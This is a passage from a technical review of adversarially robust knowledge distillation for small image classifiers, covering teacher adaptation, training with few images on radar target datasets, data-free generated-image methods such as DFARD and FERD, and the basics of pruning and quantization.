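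Yin and colleagues compared five teachers with robust accuracies from 51.72% to 59.64%. SmaraAD's students became more robust as the teachers did, while those of the KL-based methods levelled off or declined. The improvement was small, though. In their main results, replacing a teacher at 55.34% with one at 59.87% raised a ResNet-18 student from 52.36% to 52.66%, while AdaAD's student fell from 51.99% to 51.41%. None of these teachers is close to the 73.71% model, so it is unknown whether slack matching would prevent the large losses that Lee and Chung observed.

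An extended version, SmaraAD++, gives less weight to images with uncertain predictions, the opposite of SAAD's rule. It still raised the stronger teacher's student to 53.40%. It also makes the student rely more on its own outputs where the teacher does badly, which may explain the gain.

### Adapting the teacher

A teacher can also adapt to the student. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed teacher with a guide network that trains from scratch alongside the student, called the target. The guide learns to classify clean images, and the target learns to match the guide's clean-image output when under attack. An additional loss, which updates only the guide, pulls the guide's output towards the target's output on attacked images. This keeps the guide from becoming much more confident than the target can be.

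On CIFAR-10, AdaGAT's target reached 53.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.23% for LBGAT, an earlier method with a learning guide, and 53.40% for TRADES, which uses no guide. The gain over TRADES was less than half a point. The guide was a ResNet-18 and the target was a larger WideResNet-34-10, which is the reverse of compression. The results support the idea that a guide should not get too far ahead of its target, but Liu and colleagues did not test AdaGAT on a target small enough for a drone.

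Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, keep the usual large teacher and small student and add a stage in which the student's outputs retrain the teacher. CARD has three stages:

1. The teacher trains the student by an existing method, usually AdaAD.
2. The student's weights stay fixed while the teacher trains on the student's outputs.
3. The revised teacher continues training the same student with the original loss.

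In the second stage, the teacher may learn the student's mistakes. To reduce this risk, CARD alters each image slightly to make the student more likely to be right, then trains the teacher to give the student's answer to the altered image when shown the clean one. It also searches for attacked images where the teacher's output differs most from the student's clean-image output, and trains the teacher to match the student's output on them. Li and colleagues derive a condition under which the teacher's correct answers remain correct after this retraining, but the student's answers do not always meet it.

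*CARD* reports better robustness in most of its tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of Tiny-ImageNet, with clean accuracy generally preserved. If Lee and Chung's account is right, one reason may be that the teacher becomes less certain about images that are difficult for the student. The altered images in the second stage work against this because they make the student's answers more confident. Measuring the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images before and after retraining would show which effect is larger.

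## Whether robustness transfers when real images are few

Nearly every student described so far trained on 50,000 or more photographs. *Out of Thin Air* (2023) describes the usual setting for robust distillation as one in which the developer has both a robust teacher and the original training images. A developer of target-recognition software may have neither. MSTAR has about 275 training images of each vehicle, and a vehicle new to service might appear in a few dozen. The evidence on such small sets is indirect and comes from theorems about simplified data, experiments on photographs, and radar studies that do not use distillation.

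### Who is short of images

Sometimes only the student is short of images. For example, an ally might train a teacher on thousands of radar images of a vehicle, then share the network but keep the images secret. This is probably uncommon, because an organisation that owns both the teacher and its images can train the student on all of them.

When a target is rarely imaged, the teacher and the student have to learn from the same few images. The developer can still start with a teacher trained on other imagery, such as ordinary photographs or radar images of other objects, and adapt it to the target. Plenty of other radar imagery exists, but most of it shows ships. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, gathered about 100,000 radar images from eight public sources, and 90% contained ship-like targets. A realistic teacher for a rarely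 imaged military vehicle is therefore one trained on many other images but, like its student, on very few of the target.

### Why robust learning can need more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that resisting attacks can take far more training images than classifying unaltered ones. They used a toy model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which each image is a list of d pixel values:

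x = y · θ + noise

Here θ is the average image of class +1, with pixel values of typical size 1, and −θ is the average image of the other class. Each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4), up to a constant. For an image of 128 by 128 pixels, d is 16,384 and d^(1/4) is about 11, so the noise hides the class in any single pixel, and a classifier has to add up weak evidence from all the pixels.

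One labelled image is enough to classify unaltered images with at most 1% error. The classifier uses that image as a template. It multiplies each new image by the template, pixel by pixel, and the sign of the total gives the class. Resisting changes of up to ε in every pixel takes more images:

- n ≥ c₁ · ε² · √d images are enough.
- n ≤ c₂ · ε² · √d / log d images are too few for any learning method, and expected accuracy under attack is then at most about 50%, no better than guessing.

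The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d.

The √d comes from noise left in the template. Averaging n images reduces the noise in each template pixel to about σ/√n. For an unaltered image of class +1, the total is about d. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the most harmful direction lowers the total by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the template's pixels. When noise dominates the template, this reduction is about ε · d · σ/√n. The attack fails only if the reduction is less than d, which requires n > ε²σ². Since σ² is about √d, this means n > ε²√d.

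For a square greyscale image, √d is the side length in pixels, so a 128 by 128 radar image gives a factor of 128 before accounting for the constants, the logarithm and ε².

The theorem covers every method that learns from n images, including training a teacher on those images and then distilling it. In the toy model, a teacher that has seen only the student's images therefore cannot get below the limit. A teacher trained on more images of the same targets can, because it has information from images the student never receives. A teacher trained on other imagery helps only to the extent that the imagery contains information about the targets.

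### Why 128 is not a forecast

The toy model does not determine how many radar images a developer needs, partly because the usual budget of 8/255 has no fixed equivalent in the model. That budget is a share of the brightness range, while the model measures ε against the difference between the average images of the two classes. The sufficiency theorem covers values of ε up to 1/4, where 128ε² equals 8.

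The factor also assumes that one image is enough for clean accuracy. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to tasks that need n₀ images for clean accuracy, where robustness takes about ε² · √(d/n₀) times as many. If clean accuracy needs 100 images, √(d/n₀) is about 13 for a 128 by 128 image. Multiplying by ε² = 1/16 gives less than one, so the model no longer predicts that robustness needs extra images.

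Pixels in real images also aren't independent. Enlarging a radar image to 256 by 256 pixels would double √d but add no information about the vehicle, so it should not make robust learning twice as hard.

Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the number of images needed for robustness depends heavily on the type of image. In their second model, every pixel is either −1 or +1. As in the first model, one image is enough for clean accuracy, and a linear classifier needs on the order of √d images to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1 cancels any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one image to be robust. Adding a rounding layer also greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but it made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

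Their experiments support the general direction of the theorem. They trained networks without a teacher on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### What soft labels could add

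The case for distillation is that a teacher gives the student more information about each image. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a soft label contains nine independent numbers. With five images per class, a student gets either 50 hard labels or 450 independent numbers from soft labels. The teacher can also label altered copies of an image, so the number of labels isn't limited by the number of real images.

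In the toy model, this argument works perfectly if the teacher has seen enough images. A linear teacher's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. A developer could query it on one image and on 16,384 copies, each with a different pixel changed, and work out every weight from the differences in score. The student would then match the teacher on all images, including ones that look nothing like the original.

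Robust networks are roughly linear near each image, but the slopes differ from one image to another, so querying the teacher around one photograph reveals little about how it behaves around others. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* defines its method as copying the teacher within a neighbourhood of radius ε around each training image. With ε at 8/255, two images of a vehicle from different angles usually differ by far more than ε, so a test image lies outside every neighbourhood the student has seen. The student has to generalise to the new image and to the perturbations around it, and with few training images there are large gaps between the neighbourhoods.

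Radar makes these gaps worse because a vehicle's appearance changes with the viewing angle. Inkawhich trained classifiers on MSTAR images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees. With 25 labelled images of each of two vehicles, accuracy was 97.4% on images taken at 15 degrees and 90.7% at 30 degrees. The two tests used different sets of vehicles, so angle may not explain the whole drop. The images were also unaltered, so these figures don't include any further loss from an attack.

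Soft labels have another weakness when the teacher also has few images. Maroto and colleagues got their most robust students by stopping the teacher's training early. They suggest that this is partly because a teacher memorises images late in training. With only a few dozen images per class, the teacher would probably start memorising sooner and become overconfident on the same images the student has.

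### Missing labels and missing images

Carmon and colleagues tested whether robust training runs short of labels or of images. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a class to each unlabelled image.
3. Train a robust network on both sets together.

In the toy model, they proved that the extra images do not need labels. The n₀ labelled images that give clean accuracy are enough, as long as the unlabelled set grows by the ε² · √(d/n₀) factor. Their experiment on SVHN gave the same answer, with perturbations of up to 4/255 and a PGD attack:

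| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The additional images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points without their true labels and by 11.1 points with them. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled photographs and 500,000 unlabelled ones gave a more robust network than training on 50,000 labelled photographs alone. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) similarly attributes the gain from self-training to the robust network copying an ordinary one on more of the range of images it will be given.

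This counts against distillation on small sets, because a teacher supplies labels, which these networks did not lack. But the experiments don't settle the matter, because the self-training labels were hard labels from a non-robust network. The study did not test soft labels from a robust teacher on the 73,000 labelled images, and such labels might have recovered some of the 10.7 points.

Altering existing images is a poor substitute for adding new ones, at least on photographs. Carmon and colleagues applied two strong forms of augmentation to the labelled CIFAR-10 images. Both raised clean accuracy in ordinary training but gave essentially no improvement in robust training. The next section covers generated images, a more ambitious substitute.

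Unlabelled archives can help only if they contain the target. Carmon and colleagues also analysed a version of the toy model in which a fraction α of the unlabelled images belong to the two classes and the rest are noise. The number of relevant images needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If one image in ten is relevant, a developer needs ten times as many relevant images, and a hundred times as many images in total, as when all are relevant. The penalty was smaller for real networks, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still improved noticeably when half the extra photographs were irrelevant. For a rare vehicle in a large radar archive, the relevant share could be far smaller than half.

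Training on images of other objects may still help a network. Carmon and colleagues tested a network that Hendrycks and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10. It scored 57.4% under their PGD attacks, compared with 55.4% for a network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. But a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts, run on a tenth of the test set, cut the ImageNet-trained network's score to 52.9%. The advantage is small at best. Both datasets also contain ordinary photographs, and moving from photographs or ships to radar images of vehicles is a bigger step.

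### A distillation result on 4,839 images

One experiment appears to show that a student needs very few images. It is the comparison by Lee and Chung of transferable images, where attacks on the student also move the teacher, with non-transferable ones:

| Training photographs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| 45,161 non-transferable | 83.93% | 43.05% |
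| 4,839 transferable | 80.70% | 44.00% |

The student lost only 0.42 points of robust accuracy when trained on less than a tenth of the photographs. The standard deviation over three runs on the full set was 0.34 points, so the loss could be mostly due to chance.

But the student had already trained on all 50,000 photographs, because Lee and Chung restricted the images only after 90 of the 200 passes. The student in the bottom row therefore processed 4.5 million images from the full set and about 0.5 million from the subset. The experiment shows that a nearly trained student can finish its training on a small, well-chosen set, but not that a student can learn from such a set alone.

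The full-set result is also a weak baseline, because the teacher was the overconfident WideResNet-94-16, whose student did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES alone. With a better teacher, the student might have had more robustness to lose when trained on fewer real images.

When Lee and Chung measured adversarial variance, they did keep the teacher fixed while training students on smaller sets from the start, splitting CIFAR-10 into two to five parts. They report how much these students disagreed, but not the students' robust accuracy. As the parts shrank from 25,000 to 10,000 images, the variance rose from 0.0059 to 0.0168 with their best teacher and from 0.083 to 0.159 with the WideResNet-94-16.

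Part of this rise comes from the method, because two students lie closer to their own average than five do. When the differences are small, this alone would raise the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. The rest of the rise suggests that students become less stable with fewer images. Even so, the best teacher's students varied less with 10,000 photographs than the WideResNet-94-16's students did with 25,000, so the choice of teacher may matter even more on a small set.

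Results on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, provide weaker evidence. If soft labels made up for missing images, distillation should help more on CIFAR-100. Maroto and colleagues did find a larger gain over adversarial training there than on CIFAR-10, but Zi and colleagues found a smaller gain for both students they trained. The datasets also differ in how similar their classes are, so neither result isolates the effect of the number of images.

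Some methods transfer robustness without attacking the student. Lee and Chung put MixACM and adversarially robust transfer learning in this group, and say that such methods give up some robustness to avoid the computation PGD requires. That trade is less attractive on a small training set, since attacking a few hundred images takes little compute.

### Radar results with few labels

Radar researchers have made good progress on clean accuracy with few labels. Inkawhich trained a ResNet-18 without labels on the 100,000 mostly ship images. The network learned to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image and different representations to different images. Inkawhich then froze the network and trained a small classifier on top with a few labelled MSTAR images. The table compares the better of two versions of this classifier with the better of two networks trained from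 scratch, on all ten vehicle classes.

| Labelled images per class | Pre-trained on other radar images | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 65.0% |
| 25 | 90.6% | 84.5% |

None of the pre-training images showed an MSTAR vehicle, so features learned mostly from ships carry over to vehicles. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to detecting unfamiliar objects rather than resisting attacks.

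Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues (2025), in *General Feature Extraction in SAR Target Classification*, reached much higher accuracies. They pre-trained a network on 199,040 image patches from a French airborne radar, then classified MSTAR images by comparing them with the nearest labelled examples. Accuracy was 74% with one labelled image per class and 95.9% with ten. A ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ten images per class reached 52.2%. Their task was probably easier than Inkawhich's, because their version of MSTAR has seven vehicles and a calibration object that forms a clearly separate group.

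Muzeau and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, which is very weak evidence of robustness. When Carmon and colleagues used their 500,000 extra photographs for ordinary self-training, without attacks, the network reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Pre-training on unaltered radar images could easily have the same weakness.

In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a ResNet-50 on both clean and attacked MSTAR images, pulling together the internal representations of images from the same vehicle class and pushing apart those from different classes. They then added a linear classifier and trained the whole network on both kinds of image. The attacks were PGD at 8/255 and a radar-specific attack that alters only the area around the target. The network reached 99.7% accuracy on clean images and 89.6% under PGD.

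The best earlier method reached 80.92% under PGD, but it used a ResNet-18, so FACTUAL's lead may come partly from its larger network. Wang and colleagues also list plain adversarial training at 60.47% for both clean and robust accuracy. The identical figures make this baseline hard to trust, because an attack nearly always changes some answers.

FACTUAL is the best sign that robust learning is possible on a dataset as small as MSTAR. Its 27,000 training images are overlapping 88 by 88 patches that Wang and colleagues cut from fewer than 3,000 original images. CIFAR-10 has about 18 times as many original images per class, yet small networks trained on it reach only about 50% accuracy under attack. The number of images and pixels is therefore a poor guide to how hard robust learning will be. MSTAR may be easy because each image has one centred vehicle and conditions are similar in training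 and testing.

None of the radar studies discussed here measures how a student's robustness changes as its training images are reduced while its teacher stays the same. In FACTUAL, Wang and colleagues trained a fairly large network with all the labels and no teacher, and tested it with PGD rather than AutoAttack. In another radar experiment, discussed under pruning and quantization, researchers trained robust networks on 500 ship images.

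### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the number of images the student receives and keep everything else fixed. On MSTAR, the student could get 5, 25, 100 or all of the roughly 275 images per class, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. For every set, researchers would train the same small network in five ways:

1. With TRADES and no teacher.
2. By distillation from a teacher trained on all the MSTAR training images.
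3. By distillation from a teacher trained only on the student's images.
4. By distillation from a teacher trained under attack on other radar images and then on the student's images.
5. With TRADES and no teacher, after pre-training the student itself under attack on those other radar images.

The fifth network is an important control because it shows whether a good result for the adapted teacher comes from the extra radar images alone. If so, a developer could get the same benefit without distillation.

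No student should see the full MSTAR training set at any stage, and every run should have the same number of weight updates, so that students with few images don't also get less training. Images used to pick the best checkpoint have to count towards the student's image limit, because a developer with five images of a vehicle has none to spare for validation. With so few images, results will depend heavily on which ones are chosen, so each setting needs many random draws. Inkawhich averaged 250 runs, which is practical when the sets are this small.

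The main score should be accuracy under AutoAttack, measured on images from both 15 and 30 degrees. The standard test set has 2,425 images, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point for an accuracy near 50%. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10, with a teacher known to work well there, would show whether a failure on MSTAR was specific to radar.

If students of the fully trained teacher stayed robust at 25 images per class while the TRADES networks did not, soft labels would be compensating for the missing images. If both lost robustness at the same rate, the developer would need more images regardless of the teacher. For a rarely imaged vehicle, the most important comparison is between the student of the adapted teacher and the pre-trained student with no teacher, because distillation is worthwhile there only if the adapted teacher's student is clearly more robust.

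## Replacing missing images with generated ones

A developer who has a robust teacher but none of its training images can train a second network, called a generator, to make images for the student using only the teacher. On CIFAR-10, small students trained on such images are about 12 to 22 percentage points less robust than comparable students trained on real photographs. Generators trained on real images can make small networks more robust, but training one requires a large set of those images. All the accuracies in this section come from photographs, not radar images.

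### When the teacher is available but its images are not

*Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (Qu, Wang and Xiao, 2021) lists privacy, security and the expense of transmitting large datasets as reasons a developer may lack the original images. *Model Robustness Meets Data Privacy* (2023), the first version of *Out of Thin Air*, gives face photographs and medical reports as examples. In target recognition, the more likely reasons are secrecy and ownership. An ally might withhold its images because they would reveal how much detail its sensors capture, and a contractor might sell a trained network but keep the images it paid to collect.

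In these cases the teacher was trained on many images of the target. If it was trained on very few images of a vehicle, generated images can't make up for the missing ones, because everything in them comes from the teacher. Qu and Wang's group found that ordinary distillation became very inaccurate with few labelled images, while their data-free student kept its 95.42% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But that student's teacher had been trained on the original dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when a target is rare for both networks.

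Sharing only the teacher also protects the images less than the owner might expect, because some data-free methods recover recognisable pictures of the original classes from the teacher's weights.

### How DFARD works

*Out of Thin Air* introduced data-free adversarial robustness distillation (DFARD). It repeats these steps:

1. Draw random numbers z and a class y, such as truck. The generator G turns them into an image x.
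2. Give x to the teacher and the student, and adjust the generator's weights to lower its loss. The other two networks stay fixed.
3. Alter x within the perturbation budget to get an attacked image x′.
4. Train the student to give the teacher's soft label on x′.

As the student improves, the generator has to find new images that the student gets wrong. The core of the generator's loss has two terms:

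L_G = λ₁ · CE( T(x), y ) − λ₂ · KL( S(x), T(x) ), where x = G(z, y)

The first term is small when the teacher recognises x as class y. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the student and teacher disagree more. The λs are weights.

Without the first term, the generator could produce meaningless patterns on which the networks happen to disagree. Without the second, it could keep producing easy images that the student has already learned. Suppose y is truck and the generator could produce any of three images:

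| Teacher's output (truck, automobile, ship) | Student's output | L_G with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | L_G with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 30%, 60%, 10% | −0.690 | −2.281 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 5%, 5%, 90% | −0.276 | −2.662 |

With equal weights, the second image has the lowest loss. It is also the most useful, because the teacher classifies it with fairly high confidence while the student misclassifies it as an automobile. When disagreement has three times the weight, the third image has the lowest loss, although the teacher classifies it with very little confidence.

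**Adaptive weighting.** DFARD adjusts the balance between the terms during training, so the developer does not have to search for good fixed weights. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) used similar terms with fixed weights in *FERD*, a later data-free method, and their results suggest that the balance matters. When they raised the weight on recognition from 1 to 5, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 39.73% to 33.67%, and its clean accuracy fell from 81.23% to 72.97%. They attribute the drop to less varied images. The same increase in the weight on disagreement left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.64%.

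**Adaptive temperature.** The recognition term also favours images on which the teacher is nearly certain, so their soft labels are almost hard. A higher temperature τ softens them. DFARD changes τ as the student learns. A single fixed value is unlikely to suit both an untrained student and an almost fully trained one.

### The cost in robustness

DFARD's teacher is the WideResNet-34-10 that Zi and colleagues used for RSLAD, with 53.08% robust accuracy. This allows a comparison between generated images and real ones with the same teacher:

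| Training | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DFARD, generated images | 32.14% | 27.90% |
| TRADES, real images, no teacher | 49.23% | 47.17% |
| RSLAD, real images, same teacher | 51.49% | 50.17% |

ResNet-18 lost 19.4 points and MobileNetV2 lost 22.3 when generated images replaced the real photographs. DFARD still improved on earlier data-free generators, with which ResNet-18 scored about 22 to 28%. But a developer who can obtain the photographs would do far better training on them without a teacher than using DFARD without them.

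Attacking the generated images during training improves robustness, but the gain varies widely. Li and colleagues took four data-free methods designed for clean accuracy and added the RSLAD loss and PGD attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.7 to 5.3 points for ResNet-18 and by 0.4 to 11.2 points for MobileNetV2. Even without these attacks, the ResNet-18 students had 16% to 28% robust accuracy, so some of the teacher's robustness transfers through clean generated images.

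Training also takes substantial computation. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup, the student trains on about 22.5 million images, counting repeats, compared with 15 million in RSLAD's 300 passes through the real dataset. The generator needs another 44,000 weight updates. This extra training doesn't affect the speed of the finished student.

### The information argument

*Out of Thin Air* attributes the difficulty to limited information, arguing that the upper bound on the knowledge a student can receive is lower without the original data.

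The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a simple bound of this kind. Let D be the original images, T the teacher and S the student. If S learns only from T and from images generated with its help, then

I(D; S) ≤ I(D; T)

where I(D; S) measures how much the student's weights reveal about the original images. No amount of generating can add information about D that the teacher lacks. With real photographs, the student can also learn details that the teacher missed.

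The bound is correct, but a perfect copy of the teacher would satisfy it and have 53.08% robust accuracy. DFARD's ResNet-18 is 21 points below that, so the limit on the teacher's knowledge does not explain the gap.

Results on clean accuracy also count against the argument. The bound applies equally to ordinary distillation, where the loss is small. Qu and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-34 to teach a ResNet-18 without the real photographs, and reached 95.42% on CIFAR-10 and 77.05% on CIFAR-100. Four methods that used the photographs reached 95.29% to 96.30% on CIFAR-10 and 76.93% to 80.49% on CIFAR-100. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) reports similar accuracies of 95.02% and 77.02%. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, two earlier data-free methods reached only 88.5% and 93.5% on CIFAR-10, so better generators closed most of a gap that might once have seemed unavoidable.

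A more likely explanation is that poor images harm robust students more than ordinary ones. A robust student must learn to match the teacher's answer throughout a box of allowed changes around each real photograph, and it may learn little about those boxes from unrealistic images. The robust teacher may also be part of the problem. When Li and colleagues distilled it without attacks, the ResNet-18 students had 66% to 79% clean accuracy, at least eight points below the teacher's 86.55%. Qu and colleagues' student was less than two points below its ordinary teacher, although the generators also differed.

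### DERD and FERD

*DERD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two teachers, one accurate on clean images and one robust. The student learns from both on the same generated images. Because the teachers' gradients can conflict, DERD combines them with a randomised procedure meant to balance clean and robust accuracy.

FERD (fairness-enhanced data-free adversarial robustness distillation) aims to make robustness more even across classes. Li and colleagues compared it with earlier methods, including Fast (a 2022 generator, to which they added the RSLAD loss) and DFHL (a 2024 method for copying a robust network using only the classes it predicts). The teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 with 57.30% robust accuracy. The weakest class in the table is the one with the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack.

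| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, weakest class | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with RSLAD | 72.20% | 33.24% | 17.7% | 18.35% | 6.8% |
| DERD | 73.91% | 28.61% | 11.8% | 25.80% | 12.0% |
| DFARD | 67.93% | 34.48% | 12.0% | 31.81% | 8.1% |
| DFHL | 74.42% | 36.39% | 18.5% | 32.58% | 13.7% |
| FERD | 79.26% | 40.12% | 20.8% | 38.06% | 20.3% |

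DERD's ordinary teacher seems to improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness. DERD's ResNet-18 is six points more accurate than DFARD's on clean images and six points less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-100, however, DERD is more robust, with 21.01% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 20.21% for DFARD.

DFARD's advantage over Fast depends on the student. DFARD wins by 13.5 points with MobileNetV2 but by only 1.2 with ResNet-18, where Fast also has higher clean accuracy and does better on its weakest class. DFARD's adaptive settings may therefore matter most for very small networks.

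FERD is the best of these methods, and its results are further evidence that earlier students were far from an information limit. Its students are still much less robust than those trained on real data. Lee and Chung used real photographs and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher of similar robustness (56.94%) to train a ResNet-18 that reached 52.21%, about 12 points higher than FERD. On CIFAR-100, FERD's ResNet-18 reached 21.79%, about five points below the RSLAD student that Zi and colleagues trained on real photographs with a different teacher.

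### Uneven robustness between classes

Average accuracy under attack can hide a class with almost no protection. DFARD's MobileNetV2 classifies 31.81% of attacked images correctly overall but only 8.1% in its weakest class. Li and colleagues found that students tend to share their teacher's strong and weak classes, but with larger differences between classes. Generating the same number of images for every class did not prevent this. Whether an attack succeeded also depended on which wrong class it pushed the image towards. For example, attacks caused airplanes to be misclassified as trucks more easily than as other classes.

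FERD therefore generates more images of the weaker classes. It attacks the generated images and measures the teacher's margin on each one, which is the teacher's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the attack has succeeded. FERD averages the margins for each class, reverses the sign and turns the results into sampling probabilities:

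p_c = exp(−m_c) / Σ exp(−m_k)

Here m_c is the average margin for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. If the average margins for truck, automobile and ship are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the generator makes 24% trucks, 29% automobiles and 48% ships. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of the weakest class, cat, rose from 10% under equal sampling to 31%.

FERD makes two further changes to the images. It identifies features inside the teacher that a little noise easily disrupts, and trains the generator so that these features alone do not favour any class. It also spreads the training attacks over many wrong classes instead of letting them concentrate on the easiest one.

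Changing the class proportions raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack in its weakest class from 17.2% to 20.8%, with almost no effect on average clean accuracy. Even with FERD, robust accuracy in the weakest class is only about half the average. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack in the weakest tenth of classes was only 1.7% with FERD, compared with 1.5% with DFARD.

These experiments do not show that missing data causes the unevenness, because Li and colleagues did not train a student on real photographs with the same teacher. A small student might widen the differences between classes even when trained on real photographs.

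For target recognition, the weakest class may matter more than the average, because an opponent can choose which type of vehicle to disguise. CIFAR-10 has the same number of real images in every class, so its weak classes are weak because they are hard to distinguish from others under attack. With a rare target, the teacher would also have learned from few images. FERD could make the generator produce more images of that target, but they would contain only what the teacher had already learned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing the class proportions may not be enough when a class is very rare in the original data.

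The problem would also be hard to detect. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, whereas a developer might have 25 of a rare vehicle. An accuracy of 20% on 25 images has a standard error of eight percentage points, nearly as large as the difference in accuracy between the weakest classes of DFARD and FERD with ResNet-18.

### Generators trained on real images

Generated images can also add to a real dataset. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generators only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. As in robust self-training, they labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then trained a robust network on both the real and generated images. They trained this network with TRADES and without a robust teacher.

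With 100 million generated images, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose from 50.64% to 58.50%, a gain of 7.9 points, compared with the 2.3 points that RSLAD added to TRADES for the same type of network. Generated data may therefore help a small network more than a robust teacher does, if the developer has enough real images to train a good generator.

The best results came from a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in many small steps. Gowal and colleagues searched for the image most similar to each generated one. About 29% of the generated images were closest to a training photograph, another 29% to a test photograph, and the rest to another generated image. The even split between training and test photographs suggests that the model did more than copy its training set. By contrast, when they blended pairs of training photographs, a common form of augmentation, 90% of the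 blends were closest to a training photograph, so blending added little variety.

The generator's images can be somewhat useful without being realistic. Gowal and colleagues also sampled very blurry images from a simple statistical summary of each class. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on a mixture of 80% real photographs and 20% blurry images gained 0.93 points in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell when blurry images made up more than half of the mixture.

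Small networks depend more on realistic training images. In another experiment, Gowal and colleagues treated the output of one generator as the "real" images. Only 1% of the training images came from that generator, and the other 99% were blurry. Even with all ten classes represented in that 1%, a ResNet-18 was 17.37 points less robust than a WideResNet-70-16. This gap shrank when the training images closely matched the test images. A large network can learn from the few realistic images and also fit the unrealistic ones, while a small network has less capacity to do both. The students of data-free generators are small and train only on imperfect images, which may be why they do so badly.

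This approach needs real images to start with, because the generator has to learn from them what the targets look like. Gowal and colleagues had 5,000 photographs per class, and one of their generators still appeared to have slightly memorised part of the training set. With 25 radar images of a vehicle, a generator could easily reproduce them with minor changes, adding no new viewing angles or backgrounds. The 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images likewise contain no information about the classes beyond what was in the 50,000 original photographs, but they present it in a form that helps robust training.

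A generator can also bring in extra real data through the images it was trained on. For Tiny-ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet, and the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 21.56% to 26.66%. Part of that gain may come from the additional photographs. A large radar archive could help in the same way only if it contained the target. Simulated radar images could show the target, but Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* that simulated images do not perfectly match measured ones, so a small student's robustness may not carry over to measured images.

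## What pruning and quantization do to robustness

Developers usually compress a trained student again before it runs on a device. Pruning removes parts of the network, and quantization stores its numbers at lower precision. A developer can also prune a large robust network instead of distilling it into a small one. The results below come from photographs, radar images and recordings of brain activity.

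### How the two operations work

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, survey 26 methods for pruning robust networks. They write the task as a search for a mask m, a list with a one for every parameter to keep and a zero for every parameter to remove:

min over m of Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with at most k ones in m

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight in θ is multiplied by its entry in m. Removing 90% of the 11 million parameters in a ResNet-18 means setting k to 1.1 million. There are too many masks to try them all, so most methods score each parameter and remove the ones with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the absolute value of the weight.

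Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. It preserves accuracy better than structured pruning, which removes whole channels or filters, but the scattered zeros do little to speed up the network on ordinary chips.

Quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

w′ = s · round(w / s)

Networks normally use 32 bits per weight, so 8-bit weights take a quarter of the memory. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, 8 bits give values about 0.004 apart, and a weight of 0.100 is rounded to 0.098. With 4 bits the values are about 0.07 apart, and the same weight is rounded to 0.071. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished network. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training, so the weights can adapt to it.

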